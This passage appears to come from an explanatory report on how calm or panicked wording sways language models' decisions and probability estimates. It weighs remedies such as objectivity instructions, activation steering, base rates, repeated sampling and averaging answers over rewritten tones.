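*Framing Matters* reports an even worse result for an instruction to be objective. Three small open models chose between two options in moral, medical, legal and personal dilemmas. Rewording a dilemma without changing the facts reversed 22% to 32% of their decisions, depending on the model, and 51% to 53% when the models were told to be objective. But two unrelated sets of choices would also differ about half the time, so the instruction may have disrupted the models' decisions in general instead of making them more sensitive to framing.

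Changing the models' activations worked better. The method in *Framing Matters* finds the directions in which vivid or urgent wording moves the activations and removes each activation's component along them. It also adds a direction linked to the model's stated values. Combined with a prompt about those values, these changes reduced reversals to 13–21%.

Removing a "fear" direction might similarly reduce the effect of alarm on stated probabilities, but it could also remove information about real danger. Claude's "terrified" direction responded to a dangerous dose of painkillers even when the user was cheerful, so a model without it might be less responsive to an overdose.

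Warnings about a specific bias have also had little success, and the one Cho and Koshiyama tried targeted the wrong error. Putting the probabilities of both outcomes in the prompt works better, but the user has to know them already.

### Base rates and averages

A base rate gives the model a starting point that does not depend on the user's mood. In the experiment by Schoenegger and colleagues, asking for one moved the average forecast more than either emotional appeal did, but nobody has tested whether it narrows the gap between calm and frightened users. An application could keep the user's tone out of the base rate by asking for it in a separate conversation that mentions only the child's age and symptoms. The model would still have to adjust for the individual child, and alarm could influence that adjustment. A model that stays too close to the base rate would also adjust too little after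 a positive blood test.

Averaging reduces random variation, which is why running the same question ten times helped so much in Yuan and colleagues' experiments, but it does not remove an error that all the answers share. In Li and colleagues' experiments, asking the Llama model three times and averaging its confidences left the calibration error almost unchanged, at 0.276 instead of 0.277. Likewise, averaging ten answers to the same panicked message would give a more precise estimate of the probability the model gives panicked users, but it would not remove any shift caused by the panicked wording.

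An application can do more by rewriting every message in the same set of tones, from calm to panicked, and averaging the answers. As long as the rewrites preserved the facts, the average would hardly depend on the user's phrasing. In the example of the feverish child, averaging the log-odds of 1% and 5% gives 2.3%. If the true risk is 1%, this is more accurate than the 5% the panicked parent would otherwise get, but less accurate than the calm parent's 1%.
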